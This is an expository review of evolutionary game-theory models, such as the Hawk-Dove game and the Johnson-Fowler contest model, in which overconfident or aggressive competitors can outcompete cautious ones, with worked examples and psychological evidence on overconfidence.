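# Evolutionary models in which overconfidence and aggression outcompete cautious rivals

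## Contests, evolutionary stability and the meaning of overconfidence

Evolutionary models of conflict describe populations whose members compete for something valuable. Some fight readily, some give way, and some misjudge their own strength. Behaviour that earns more becomes more common, and the modeller works out which behaviour remains in the end. Biologists built the first of these models in the 1970s, partly to explain why animals with dangerous horns and teeth so rarely kill one another. Economists and political scientists have since applied the method to markets, lawsuits and wars, and lately to races between AI developers. In several of the models, competitors who overrate themselves or attack too readily can displace rivals who judge accurately and act with care.

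The result is odd because a false belief should harm its holder. A competitor that overestimates its strength will start fights that it loses. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, take it as their null hypothesis that such biases die out. They point out that a large class of economic models also assumes that evolution or learning rewards correct beliefs until the incorrect ones disappear. Yet psychologists keep finding overconfidence, and historians and economists have blamed it for the First World War, the Vietnam War and the 2008 financial crisis. Either the errors do less harm than they seem to, at least on average, or they are less common than they seem. Johnson and Fowler argue for the first explanation. In their model, overconfidence is an advantage when the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting for it. Some psychologists and economists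 have argued for a version of the second.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The simplest contest model leaves beliefs out altogether. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a form of it in 1973. Two animals meet over a resource of value r. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury; a Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning and the loser bears an injury that costs c, so each can expect (r − c)/2. Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, give the standard payoffs, which go to the animal named at the left of each row:

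| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (r − c)/2 | r |
| Dove | 0 | r/2 |

Suppose the resource is worth r = 2, an injury costs c = 4, and half the population are Hawks. A Hawk meets another Hawk half the time, for an average payoff of −1, and a Dove half the time, for 2, so it expects 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. A Dove gets nothing from Hawks and 1 from each fellow Dove, so it also expects 0.5. Because the payoffs are equal, the mixture doesn't change. With 60% Hawks, the Hawks earn 0.2 and the Doves 0.4, because Hawks meet each other more often. With 40% Hawks, the figures are 0.8 and 0.6. In both cases the population moves back towards half Hawks and half Doves. In general, the share of Hawks settles at r/c when c is greater than r.

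In a population made up only of Doves, each would earn 1, twice what everyone earns in the mixture. Such a population cannot last, because a single Hawk among Doves earns 2. Strategies spread in these models by earning more than their rivals, so a strategy can spread even while it lowers everyone's payoff, including that of the individuals who use it.

If the value of the resource rises to 6 and the injury stays at 4, a Hawk gets an average of 1 against another Hawk, where a Dove would get 0, and 6 against a Dove, where a Dove would get 3. Fighting is therefore the better choice against either opponent, and the cautious Doves die out even though nobody holds a false belief. Every meeting then ends in a fight, and everyone averages 1 instead of the 3 they would get in a population of Doves.

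Doves survive more easily in larger groups. Chen and colleagues extend the Hawk-Dove game to groups of N animals and find that Doves die out only if the harm from an injury is less than r/(N − 1), where r is the value of the resource. In groups of five, some Doves survive if that harm is slightly more than a quarter of the resource's value, because several Hawks injure each other over a single prize.

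### Evolutionary stability and how selection works

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Maynard Smith and Price gave a test for it. Call the common strategy S and a rare newcomer T. Then S is stable if it meets one of two conditions whatever T may be:

1. Against an opponent who plays S, S earns more than T does.
2. Against such an opponent the two earn the same, but S does better than T when the opponent plays T.

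When S is common, nearly every opponent plays S, so a strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against S. The rare meetings with T decide the outcome only if S and T do equally well against S. With a resource of 6, Hawk meets the first condition because a Hawk gets 1 against Hawks and a Dove gets 0. With a resource of 2, neither pure strategy is stable, because a rare Dove gets 0 among Hawks that average −1, and a rare Hawk gets 2 among Doves that get 1. The stable strategy in that case is to play Hawk at random half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, so the second condition applies. The mixed strategy meets that condition because it earns −0.5 against pure Hawks, who earn −1 against each other, and 1.5 against pure Doves, who earn 1 against each other. A strategy's stability does not depend on whether it is good for the population or whether the beliefs behind it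 are true.

To model how a population reaches a stable state, Chen and colleagues use the replicator equation, in which the share x of Doves changes at the rate x(f_D − f), where f_D is the average payoff to Doves and f is the average payoff across the population. In the first example, with 60% Hawks, Doves earn 0.4 against a population average of 0.28, so their share grows at a rate of 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.28) = 0.048.

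The equation is not specific to genes. It fits inheritance, where animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, but it fits imitation about as well. For finite populations, Chen and colleagues draw two individuals at random and let one replace the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), where d is the payoff advantage of the replacer and w is the strength of selection. With an advantage of 1, that probability is 73% when w = 1 and 50% when w = 0. The rule can describe birth and death, or a trader copying a colleague with a bigger bonus. Elimination can also change a population without any competitor changing its behavior, as when reckless firms drive careful ones into bankruptcy or aggressive states conquer peaceful ones. Johnson and Fowler apply their model to all of these, from negotiators and banks to armies and states, and expect overconfidence to spread much faster by imitation and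 learning than by genes.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

A model of overconfidence has to give its competitors beliefs about themselves, which Hawks and Doves lack. It matters which error those competitors make, because psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is believing that your performance or ability is better than it is. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you are better than others, or exaggerating how much better you are. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

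To measure all three at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, participants spread probabilities over the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more money the more accurate they were. Overestimation is the score a person expected minus the score that person got. Overplacement is the lead a person believed in minus the actual lead. The averages below come from the stage when participants had taken the quiz but had not yet seen the answers:

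| Quiz | Actual score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors were reversed. Participants showed overprecision at every level of difficulty. The ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time.

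Moore and Healy explain the flip by the information people have. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose a student expects 5 out of 10 on a quiz, finds it very hard and scores 1. She infers that the quiz was hard for everyone but that she may also have been unlucky, so she guesses that others scored 3. If she is unsure of her own score, she may guess that it was 2. Her reasoning is sound, but she has overestimated her score by one point and placed herself below the others.

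In the contest models, competitors must compare themselves with a rival. In Johnson and Fowler's model, a competitor adds a bias k to its own true strength, perceives the rival's strength with an error that averages zero, and claims the resource if it looks like the stronger of the two. A positive k is overestimation by definition. It also amounts to overplacement, because the competitor does not overestimate the rival to match. The student with the brutal quiz would behave like an underconfident player in such a contest, even though she overrates her own score. The model has no separate parameter for overprecision.

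### Overconfidence, aggression and risk-taking

Suppose three governments each consider seizing the same disputed island. Success would be worth 10, an attack uses up resources worth 5 whether or not it works, and the true chance of success is 40%. The expected result is 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1, so attacking is a mistake on average.

The first government believes its chance is 60%, counts on a gain of 1, and attacks. It is overconfident. The second knows that the chance is 40% and attacks all the same, because its leader will lose office without a spectacular success and prefers a bad gamble to none. That is risk-taking. The third has a standing rule to meet any rival presence on the island with force, and never works out the odds. That is aggression. (A government that judged its own forces correctly but counted on good weather would show optimism bias, which need not involve one's own ability.)

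The three attacks look identical to an observer, but the governments would respond differently if circumstances changed. Accurate intelligence about the enemy would stop the first government but not the second, which already has it. A safer hold on office might stop the second, while the third would attack even with a 5% chance of winning.

Records of who attacked whom are not enough to identify which trait was at work, and the mathematics has the same ambiguity. Johnson and Fowler show that a Hawk is equivalent to a player with infinite overconfidence, and a Dove to one with infinite underconfidence. The competitors in their model neither seek nor avoid risk, but they act as if they were weighing a gamble.

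### How well established overconfidence is

The evidence for overplacement appears strong. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2020) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* and found a robust tendency for people to rate themselves above their average peer, with an effect size of 0.78 standard deviations. They noted that publication bias may be a concern in parts of the literature.

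Whether people rate themselves above or below average depends on what researchers ask about, though. Moore and Small (2007) collect cases in which people rate themselves below average, such as juggling, living past 100 and coping with the death of a loved one. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the original experiment on this pattern with 756 American online workers and also found that people rated themselves above average for easy abilities and below average for difficult ones. The effect persists in direct competition. In a study that Moore and Healy cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average, although the true average must be about 50%.

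The surveys themselves are also open to a statistical objection. In a well-known one, 77% of Swedish respondents considered themselves safer drivers than the median. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, show that a majority can rationally say this. For example, a population might be one-third low-skilled, one-third medium and one-third highly skilled drivers, with accident chances of 4/5, 2/5 and 0 in a given period. Nobody knows their own type at the start. After one period, 3/5 of drivers have had no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of them should believe that they are highly skilled with probability 5/9, medium with 1/3 and low with 1/9. Their expected accident chance is then 2/9, below the population average of 2/5, so 60% of drivers rationally rank themselves above average. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, extend the argument to hard tasks, where most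 people can rationally rank themselves below average.

Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that their argument removes one kind of evidence for overconfidence without showing that people judge themselves correctly. Four years after their 2011 paper, they worked with Moore, whose research it had challenged, on two experiments designed to meet their objection. *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?* reports more overplacement than a rational population interested only in money could produce, though both experiments used easy quizzes. Real overplacement on easy tasks therefore seems fairly secure, but Johnson and Fowler are too quick to treat the psychological literature as having demonstrated a general human tendency to overrate oneself against rivals. Their model allows for underconfidence when people face damaging fights over small prizes, whereas in experiments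 underconfidence is tied to difficult tasks.

Selection also requires lasting differences between competitors, and psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is one. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found that people who overestimated or overplaced themselves on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another, with average correlations of 0.12 and 0.10. Overprecision was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.68. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, combined many measures per person and found a stable core common to all three kinds. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a joint study by two research teams that agreed on the tests in advance, used tasks on which success was meant to be random, so that skill would not affect the results. Some of its 942 participants still consistently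 expected to do well across tasks, and the teams concluded that overconfidence might be a trait.

Genes account for a modest part of the differences in overconfidence between people. In *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, Tymula and colleagues (2025) studied 1,120 twins and estimated that about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% of the variation in overplacement is heritable, with most of the rest due to each person's own circumstances. Natural selection could therefore still act on overconfidence today, though imitation and learning probably have more variation to act on. We can infer little about the distant past from these estimates, because a bias that selection had already pushed to the same level in everyone would show no heritable differences.

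## The Johnson-Fowler model of contested resources

Johnson and Fowler's model, published in *Nature* in 2011, describes one way selection could favor overconfidence. Earlier authors had suggested that overconfidence might raise ambition, morale or persistence, or make a bluff more convincing. The model leaves out these benefits and assumes that overconfidence affects only the decision whether to compete. Overconfidence is still an advantage in the model if the prize is large enough.

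### The rules

Two competitors, i and j, meet over a resource of value r. Each has a true strength, θ_i or θ_j, which could stand for fighting ability, money or anything else that decides a conflict. Neither knows exactly how it compares with the other. Competitor i decides what to do in three steps:

1. It judges its own strength to be θ_i + k_i, where k_i is its bias. A positive bias is overconfidence, a negative one is underconfidence, and a competitor with k = 0 is unbiased.
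2. It judges its rival's strength to be θ_j + e_i, where e_i is a random error that averages zero.
3. It claims the resource if θ_i + k_i is greater than θ_j + e_i, and otherwise stays out.

Competitor j follows the same steps with its own bias and error. In the simpler version of the model, each error is +ε or −ε with equal probability. In the other version, it is normally distributed with standard deviation ε.

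If neither competitor claims the resource, nobody gets it. If only one does, that one takes it without a fight. If both do, there is a conflict: each pays a cost c, and the stronger one gets the resource. A competitor's payoff therefore differs from zero in only three cases, and its expected fitness is

In the Johnson-Fowler model, an individual that claims a resource unopposed gains its value, r. If two individuals claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. An individual that makes no claim gains and loses nothing. The expected payoff to individual i is therefore W_i = r × P(only i claims) + (r − c) × P(both claim, i is stronger) − c × P(both claim, i is weaker).

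Bias does not appear in the formula directly. It matters because it changes how often each of the three cases comes up.

Suppose a company has a strength of 5 and misjudges its rival's strength by 1 in either direction. If the rival's true strength is 4.5, it looks like either 5.5 or 3.5, so an unbiased company backs down half the time from a contest it would win. A company with a bias of 1 believes its own strength is 6 and always claims. But if the rival's true strength is 6.5, it looks like either 7.5 or 5.5. The unbiased company always stays out, as it should, while the overconfident one claims half the time and loses. Overconfidence is the better strategy if the prizes gained from weaker rivals outweigh the losses in fights with stronger ones.

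### A worked case

To add up these gains and losses, suppose the resource is worth 2, the loss from conflict is 1, the error is ±1, and the difference in strength between two randomly chosen competitors follows a standard normal distribution. The competitors' strengths then differ by less than 1 in about two-thirds of meetings.

The table sorts meetings by the player's lead, which is how much stronger it is than its rival. A negative lead means the rival is stronger. The third and fourth columns give the average value of claiming the resource, which depends on how often the rival also claims it. The last two columns give the share of meetings in each row in which the player claims the resource.

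| Player's true lead | Share of meetings | Value of a claim against an unbiased rival | Value of a claim against an overconfident rival (k = 1) | Unbiased player claims | Overconfident player claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 2.3% | −1 | −1 | Never | Never |
| −2 to −1 | 13.6% | −1 | −1 | Never | Half the time |
| −1 to 0 | 34.1% | 0.5 | −1 | Half the time | Half the time |
| 0 to 1 | 34.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Half the time | Always |
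| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 2 | 1.5 | Always | Always |
| Above 2 | 2.3% | 2 | 2 | Always | Always |

For example, a player with a lead between 0 and 1 faces a claim from an unbiased rival half the time. It gets the resource either way but pays for a conflict in half the cases, so its claim is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying each value by the share of meetings and by how often the player claims, then adding up the rows, gives these payoffs to the player named at the left:

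| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.659 | 0.335 |
| Overconfident | 0.847 | 0.523 |

The overconfident player earns 0.188 more against either kind of rival. Its additional claims against rivals weaker by up to 1 gain it 0.256, while those against rivals stronger by between 1 and 2 lose it 0.068. In the replicator equation, a constant advantage of 0.188 increases overconfident players from 1% of the population to half in about 24 units of time, and to 99% in another 24.

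By then everyone is worse off, because two overconfident players earn 0.523 each, while two unbiased ones earn 0.659. Yet each player earns more by being overconfident, whether or not its rival is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise. Two unbiased players fight in 17% of their meetings and leave the resource unclaimed in another 17%. Two overconfident players never leave it unclaimed, because the stronger one always claims it, but they fight in 48% of their meetings.

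Overconfidence can also benefit the population if the resource is valuable enough. As its value rises, leaving it unclaimed becomes a greater loss and the cost of fighting matters less. With the same errors and the same distribution of strengths, two overconfident players earn more than two unbiased ones if r/c is above about 3.6. Between 0.9 and 3.6, overconfidence spreads but leaves the population worse off.

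### Stable populations with two-point errors

When the error in judging a rival is either +ε or −ε, a player with a bias of ε overestimates itself by as much as it misjudges the rival. If it overestimates the rival, the two mistakes cancel and it judges correctly which of them is stronger. If it underestimates the rival, the mistakes add up and it will claim against anyone up to 2ε stronger. An underconfident player with a bias of −ε never claims against a stronger rival, but half the time it backs down from rivals up to 2ε weaker.

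The model's thresholds come from comparing these two players. The overconfident one makes every claim the underconfident one makes. It also claims half the time against rivals up to 2ε weaker and half the time against rivals up to 2ε stronger. These two groups of extra claims are equally common because one player's lead is the other's deficit.

In an overconfident population, the weaker rivals in these meetings fight back half the time, so a claim against one is worth r − c/2. The stronger rivals always fight and win, so a claim against one is worth −c. The extra claims bring a net gain on average if r − 3c/2 is positive, that is, if r/c is greater than 3/2. In an underconfident population, weaker rivals never fight back, so a claim against one is worth r. Stronger rivals fight back half the time, so a claim against one is worth (r − c)/2. The extra claims then bring a net gain on average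 if r/c is greater than 1/3.

Between the two thresholds, each type does better when it is rare. Overconfident players gain from the timidity of an underconfident population, and underconfident players avoid the fights that weaken an overconfident one. The population therefore settles at a mixture of the two types.

| Benefit-cost ratio | Stable population |
|---|---|
| r/c below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident (k = −ε) |
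| r/c between 1/3 and 3/2 | A share (3r − c)/(r + 2c) is overconfident (k = ε) and the rest are underconfident (k = −ε) |
| r/c above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident (k = ε) |

When the resource's value equals the loss from a conflict, for instance, two-thirds of the population are overconfident and one-third underconfident. These results do not depend on the exact distribution of strengths, as long as it is symmetric and close matches are more common than lopsided ones. Under those conditions, no competitor with a different size of bias, or with no bias, can invade the three populations in the table.

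Johnson and Fowler find that an unbiased population can also be stable, but only under limited conditions. It resists small biases in either direction whenever r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2. Larger biases are harder to keep out. A player with a bias of ε makes claims that an unbiased player would not. Those against rivals up to ε weaker are worth r − c/2 each, and those against rivals between ε and 2ε stronger lose c each. The losses are rarer than the gains because large differences in strength are rarer than small ones.

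With standard normal differences in strength and an error of ±1, a bias of +1 is therefore an advantage when r/c is above 0.90, and a bias of −1 is an advantage when r/c is below 0.56. An unbiased population can resist invasion by both biased types only between these values. This range shrinks as errors grow and disappears once ε exceeds about 1.35. Within the range, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident players is also stable, so the outcome depends on the population's history. A fifth equilibrium, in which all three types do equally well, lies between those two stable states. It is unstable, so a small disturbance will send the population towards one of the others.

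The two-point version is easy to work with, but real errors rarely come in exactly two sizes. An unbiased player on the verge of changing its decision always faces a rival who is exactly ε stronger or ε weaker, and the rival's behaviour also changes abruptly at those points. This causes both the wide range in which small biases fail and the stable mixtures, which all disappear when errors follow a normal distribution.

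### Normal errors

*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) puts the threshold for overconfidence at about r/c = 0.7 when errors are normally distributed, so that small errors are common and large ones rare. This is less than half the threshold for two-point errors. Competitors can therefore gain by overrating themselves even if the resource is worth less than each side would lose in a conflict over it.

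Zero bias is stable only if claiming a resource against a rival who looks equally strong is worth exactly zero on average. In an unbiased population, a player facing such a rival would make the claim if it were slightly overconfident, but not if it were slightly underconfident. Some overconfidence therefore pays when the claim is worth more than zero, and some underconfidence pays when it is worth less.

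Measure strengths in units such that the difference between two random competitors has a standard deviation of 1, and let ε also be 1. The rival is equally likely to be stronger or weaker, so it makes a claim half the time. It tends to do so when it is in fact stronger, since its own impression of the contest is partly accurate. The outcomes of the player's claim are therefore:

- In 50% of cases the rival stays out, and the player gains r.
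- In 15.2% the rival fights but is weaker, and the player gains r − c.
- In 34.8% the rival fights and is stronger, and the player loses c.

On average the claim is worth 0.652r − 0.5c, which is zero when r/c = 0.77.

For other sizes of error, only the division of the fights changes. Given an apparent tie, the true difference in strength follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε/√(1 + ε²). The rival claims if its error is small or negative enough to make it look like the stronger side. Because both quantities are normal and independent, the chance that the rival fights and is weaker is the size of an angle divided by a full circle, and comes to 1/4 − arctan(1/√(1 + ε²))/(2π). Setting the value of the claim to zero gives the line on which zero bias is stable:

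r/c = 1 / (3/2 − arctan(1/√(1 + ε²))/π)

The threshold ratio is 0.80 when errors are tiny, 0.77 at ε = 1 and 0.67 when errors are very large. About 0.7 is therefore a fair summary, though the threshold falls somewhat as competitors become worse at judging each other. An unbiased population can be stable only exactly at the threshold. If the resource becomes slightly more valuable, mildly overconfident players will start to spread.

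### How much overconfidence pays

Above the line, the most successful bias has a limit. A player with a very large bias attacks almost everyone, including rivals who are far stronger. For each combination of r/c and ε, exactly one bias is the best reply to a population that shares it, and no competitor with a different bias can invade. Calculated from the rules of the model, with strengths in the same units, this stable bias is:

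| r/c | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.18 | 3.35 |

The bias grows with the value of the resource. It also grows more than proportionally with uncertainty. For a resource worth twice the cost of conflict, quadrupling the error from 0.5 to 2 makes the best bias six times as large. In the two-point version, the bias in a fully overconfident population simply equals ε.

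Uncertainty has this effect because the competitors take their impressions at face value. Suppose a rival looks one unit stronger than the player. If the uncertainty ε is 0.5, the rival's true advantage is 0.8 on average, and the chance that it is actually weaker is 4%. If ε is 2, the average advantage is 0.2 and the chance is 41%. In the second case, the rival is worth challenging for a valuable prize, but a player who goes by appearances will back down unless it overrates itself. When prizes are small, the same uncertainty increases underconfidence, because players then do better to back down even from many rivals who look weaker.

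If competitors could see each other's strength perfectly, bias would give them no advantage, because the stronger one would claim the resource and the weaker one would stay out.

Biases might also reinforce each other, with each side becoming bolder because the other has. Johnson and colleagues raise this possibility for cases where several individuals must manage the risk of misjudging one another. Their example is courtship, where men who overestimate women's interest may make women more guarded, which favours more overestimation.

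In the contest model, the best level of bias falls as overconfidence spreads, because an overconfident rival is more likely to fight, which makes claiming the resource when unsure of winning worth less. When the resource is worth twice the cost of a fight (r/c = 2) and errors are normal with size 1, the best bias is about 1.34 in an unbiased population and falls until it settles at 0.66. The first overconfident players should therefore be bolder than those that remain in the end.

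### Hawks, Doves and unclaimed resources

The Hawk-Dove game is the extreme case of the model in which biases are infinitely large, so Hawks always claim the resource and Doves never do, regardless of their competitor's strength.

The Johnson-Fowler model's payoffs differ slightly from those of the standard Hawk-Dove game. Both sides incur the cost c in a conflict, so two Hawks of random strength can each expect r/2 − c instead of (r − c)/2. Two Doves get nothing, whereas in the standard game they average r/2 each. If only Hawks and Doves exist, Hawks take over completely once r/c reaches 2.

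Such Hawks do badly once a rival with some ability to judge strength appears. In the worked case, with r = 2, c = 1 and two-point errors of size 1, Hawks earn 0 against each other. A player with a bias of 1 earns 0.26 against them because it avoids some of the fights it would lose. The model therefore supports limited overconfidence, but it supports indiscriminate aggression only if competitors can learn nothing from looking at each other.

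An important assumption of the Johnson-Fowler model is that the resource is lost when two cautious competitors both stay out. This is reasonable for a fleeting opportunity, such as a prey animal that will run away, but less so for a market that two firms could share or land that two states could divide.

If competitors who both stay out split the resource evenly, as Doves do on average in the standard game, a claim against a rival who stays out gains only r/2, because the player would have received the other half anyway. With two-point errors, the threshold above which everyone is overconfident rises from 3/2 to 2. With normal errors of size 1, the threshold for overconfidence rises from 0.77 to 1.24. Overconfidence can still spread, but only if the resource is worth clearly more than a conflict costs each side. The original model's thresholds are therefore best read as applying to resources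 that vanish if nobody takes them.

Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, applied the same payoffs to a more complicated contest, in which competitors meet only their neighbours on a network and can bluff and be punished for it. They found that r/c had little effect on overconfidence. This is weaker evidence against the thresholds than it first appears, because their competitors made no random errors about each other and could not have a bias below zero, which ruled out a switch to underconfidence at low values of r/c.

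### Three players and unequal costs

The same reasoning can cover a third player, or conflicts that harm one side more than the other. One can find the effect of a third player by again calculating what a claim is worth to an unbiased player on the verge of making one, as with the line for normal errors.

A three-player version of the model could assume that a player claims only if it looks stronger than both rivals, that the strongest claimant wins, and that everyone in a conflict loses c. When errors are tiny, the threshold stays at 0.80, because a player in doubt is almost exactly as strong as its strongest rival, and the weakest of the three can see that it has no chance.

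When errors are very large, each player is almost guessing. A player makes a claim only if it seems stronger than both rivals, which happens a quarter of the time. So both rivals stay out in 9/16 of cases, exactly one makes a claim in 6/16, and both do in 1/16. A player who makes a claim has an even chance of winning against one rival and a one-in-three chance against two, so it gets the resource with a probability of 9/16 + 3/16 + 1/48, or 77%. It ends up in a conflict 44% of the time. The threshold is 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57, compared with 0.67 for two players. If a conflict with two rivals costs twice as much as one with a single rival, the threshold is 0.65, still slightly below the two-player value.

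In this version of the Johnson-Fowler model, larger groups favor overconfidence because extra rivals make each unbiased player more hesitant, so a player who does not hold back has more to gain. When errors are very large, three unbiased players leave the resource unclaimed 42% of the time, against 25% for two. In the N-person Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, larger groups make it easier for Doves to survive, because Hawks fight regardless of their chances and having more of them in a group leads to more injuries.

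A conflict often harms the loser more than the winner, so the model can use separate values, with l for the loser's reduction in fitness and w for the winner's. With two-point errors, everyone becomes overconfident if r is greater than l + w/2 and underconfident if r is less than l/3. The harm to the winner matters less because a player that claims the resource against a weaker rival often meets no resistance. It does not affect the lower threshold because a weaker rival never fights back in an underconfident population.

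With normal errors of size 1, a doubtful claim is worth making if 0.652r is greater than 0.348l + 0.152w, so a unit of damage to the loser counts more than twice as much as a unit of damage to the winner. If winners suffer no damage and losers still suffer c, overconfidence is easier to sustain, because the threshold for r/c drops from 0.77 to 0.53. But if the total damage stays the same and the loser bears all of it, the threshold rises to 1.07. Overconfidence thus does best where losers suffer little more damage than winners, and worse where losing a fight means losing nearly everything.

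### Costly errors and the role of the decision rule

Johnson and colleagues treat the model as an example of error management, the idea that a decision-maker who cannot avoid mistakes should lean towards the less harmful kind. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off because of burnt toast is better than one that sometimes misses a fire. Here, the two mistakes are fighting a stronger rival and leaving a resource to a weaker one. A bias towards claiming reduces the total loss when the prize is large, because missing it is then the worse mistake. Underconfidence is the better bias when the prize is small and defeat is worse.

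The same review lists an earlier model by the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle, in which optimism evolves when the benefit of an action is greater than its cost. Johnson and colleagues consider the resemblance striking because the contest model assumed nothing about error management. They cite several other models with a similar logic, such as one in which animals that overestimate the risk from predators, and are therefore cautious, survive more often than those that judge it correctly. Error management can thus favour either boldness or caution, depending on the ratio of benefit to cost.

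The contest model adds to the smoke-alarm analogy because the expected loss from claiming a resource depends on how bold one's rivals are, whereas other people's alarms don't affect the chance of a fire. This dependence explains why a stable population can contain both overconfident and underconfident players under two-point errors, and why the best bias under normally distributed errors falls as overconfidence spreads. It also explains why a bias can be the best choice for each individual while lowering everyone's payoff.

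In *Selection for positive illusions*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) accepted that an overly positive self-image can be an advantage when the rewards are large enough, and identified the assumption on which this result depends. Competitors in the model follow a fixed rule of claiming the resource when they believe they are stronger. The rule ignores the value of the prize, the cost of a fight and the chance that the rival will back down. A good decision depends on all three, and in the model only the bias in self-image can make up for leaving them out.

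Van Veelen and Nowak point out that a winning strategy could work in two ways. Competitors might follow the simple rule and overestimate themselves, or they might judge their strength correctly and be willing to fight rivals who seem slightly stronger. A company of strength 5 that believes its strength is 6 makes the same claims as one that knows its strength is 5, if both attack any rival that looks weaker than 6. Their payoffs are identical, so selection on results alone cannot favour one over the other.

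Johnson and colleagues present a related equivalence as a strength of the model. A biased competitor behaves like a fully informed rational one that adds a particular "risk premium" to its decisions, but it needs much less information. They suggest that natural selection may have favoured biases because these take less time or effort than a full calculation, or could develop more easily from existing mental mechanisms. These reasons are plausible but come from outside the contest model, in which calculation takes no time or effort and every competitor already follows the same rule.

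Van Veelen and Nowak leave open which of the two strategies describes people better, and suggest that further theory and experiments might decide it. They also mention that overconfidence could evolve in another way, if it lowers the average payoff but produces most of the top performers. This would require strong selection for the very best results, but not the Johnson-Fowler decision rule.

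## Whether selection favours false beliefs or only bolder decisions

Van Veelen and Nowak's two strategies, overrating oneself and knowingly taking on slightly stronger rivals, lead to the same claims and the same payoffs, so the contest model does not settle whether selection favours a false belief or only a bolder decision. The same doubt applies to error management theory, the wider account under which Johnson and colleagues place the model.

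### Why frequent failure can be the best policy

The theory borrows from signal detection, the study of how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise. Anyone who acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes act in vain and sometimes miss a real danger or opportunity, and making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Haselton and Nettle argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that if one mistake did more harm throughout our evolutionary past, selection favoured minds that lean towards the other.

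The best rule follows from a short calculation. Let B be the net gain from an attempt that succeeds, C the loss from one that fails, and p the chance of success. Not trying brings nothing, while trying brings pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is more than zero when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a firm gains 8 million from a winning bid for a contract, after expenses, and loses 2 million on a failed bid. It should bid whenever its chance of winning is above 2/(8 + 2), or 20%. If ten contracts come up and it has a 30% chance at each, it can expect to win three and lose seven, for a profit of 24 − 14 = 10 million. A firm that bid only when it was more likely to win than lose would skip all ten and earn nothing.

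The chance of success needed to justify acting is 50% when gain and loss are equal, 33% when the gain is twice the loss, and 10% when it is nine times the loss. Because this threshold falls fastest as the gain first rises above the loss, even a modest difference between the two can justify acting on poor odds.

In one of Haselton and Nettle's examples, an animal sees something long and thin in the grass. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, while staying near a snake may do 50 units of harm. Moving prevents that harm, so the animal should move if the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. The same rule can also lead to caution. In another example, a woman judges whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. If desertion would do her 30 units of harm and missing a committed partner would do 5, she should trust him only if the chance that he will stay is above 30/35,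 or about 86%.

### Identical choices from different beliefs

This arithmetic does not require a mistaken belief. For example, an accurate firm and an overconfident firm might bid for the same contracts. The accurate firm bids when its chances are above 20%. The overconfident firm bids only when it thinks it will probably win, but it overestimates its odds by a factor of four. Odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, look even to it, so it also bids when its true chances are above 20%.

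| True chance of winning | Overconfident firm's estimate | Accurate firm, threshold 20% | Overconfident firm, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | Stays out | Stays out |
| 15% | 41% | Stays out | Stays out |
| 25% | 57% | Bids | Bids |
| 40% | 73% | Bids | Bids |

The two firms make the same choice at every true chance of winning, so they earn the same. Their choices match exactly for any stakes if the overconfident firm multiplies its odds of winning by B/C. An observer with a complete record of their bids and profits could not tell which firm was overconfident, but could find out by asking both firms to estimate their chances.

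McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish biased behaviour from biased cognition. They call behaviour biased if most of its errors are of one kind, and cognition biased if beliefs depart systematically from those that Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence. In their example, the actor George Clooney loses so little from a rejection that a 1% chance of success is enough for him to approach a woman. If he knows that 2% of women would welcome him, he will approach all of them and fail 98% of the time without holding any false beliefs.

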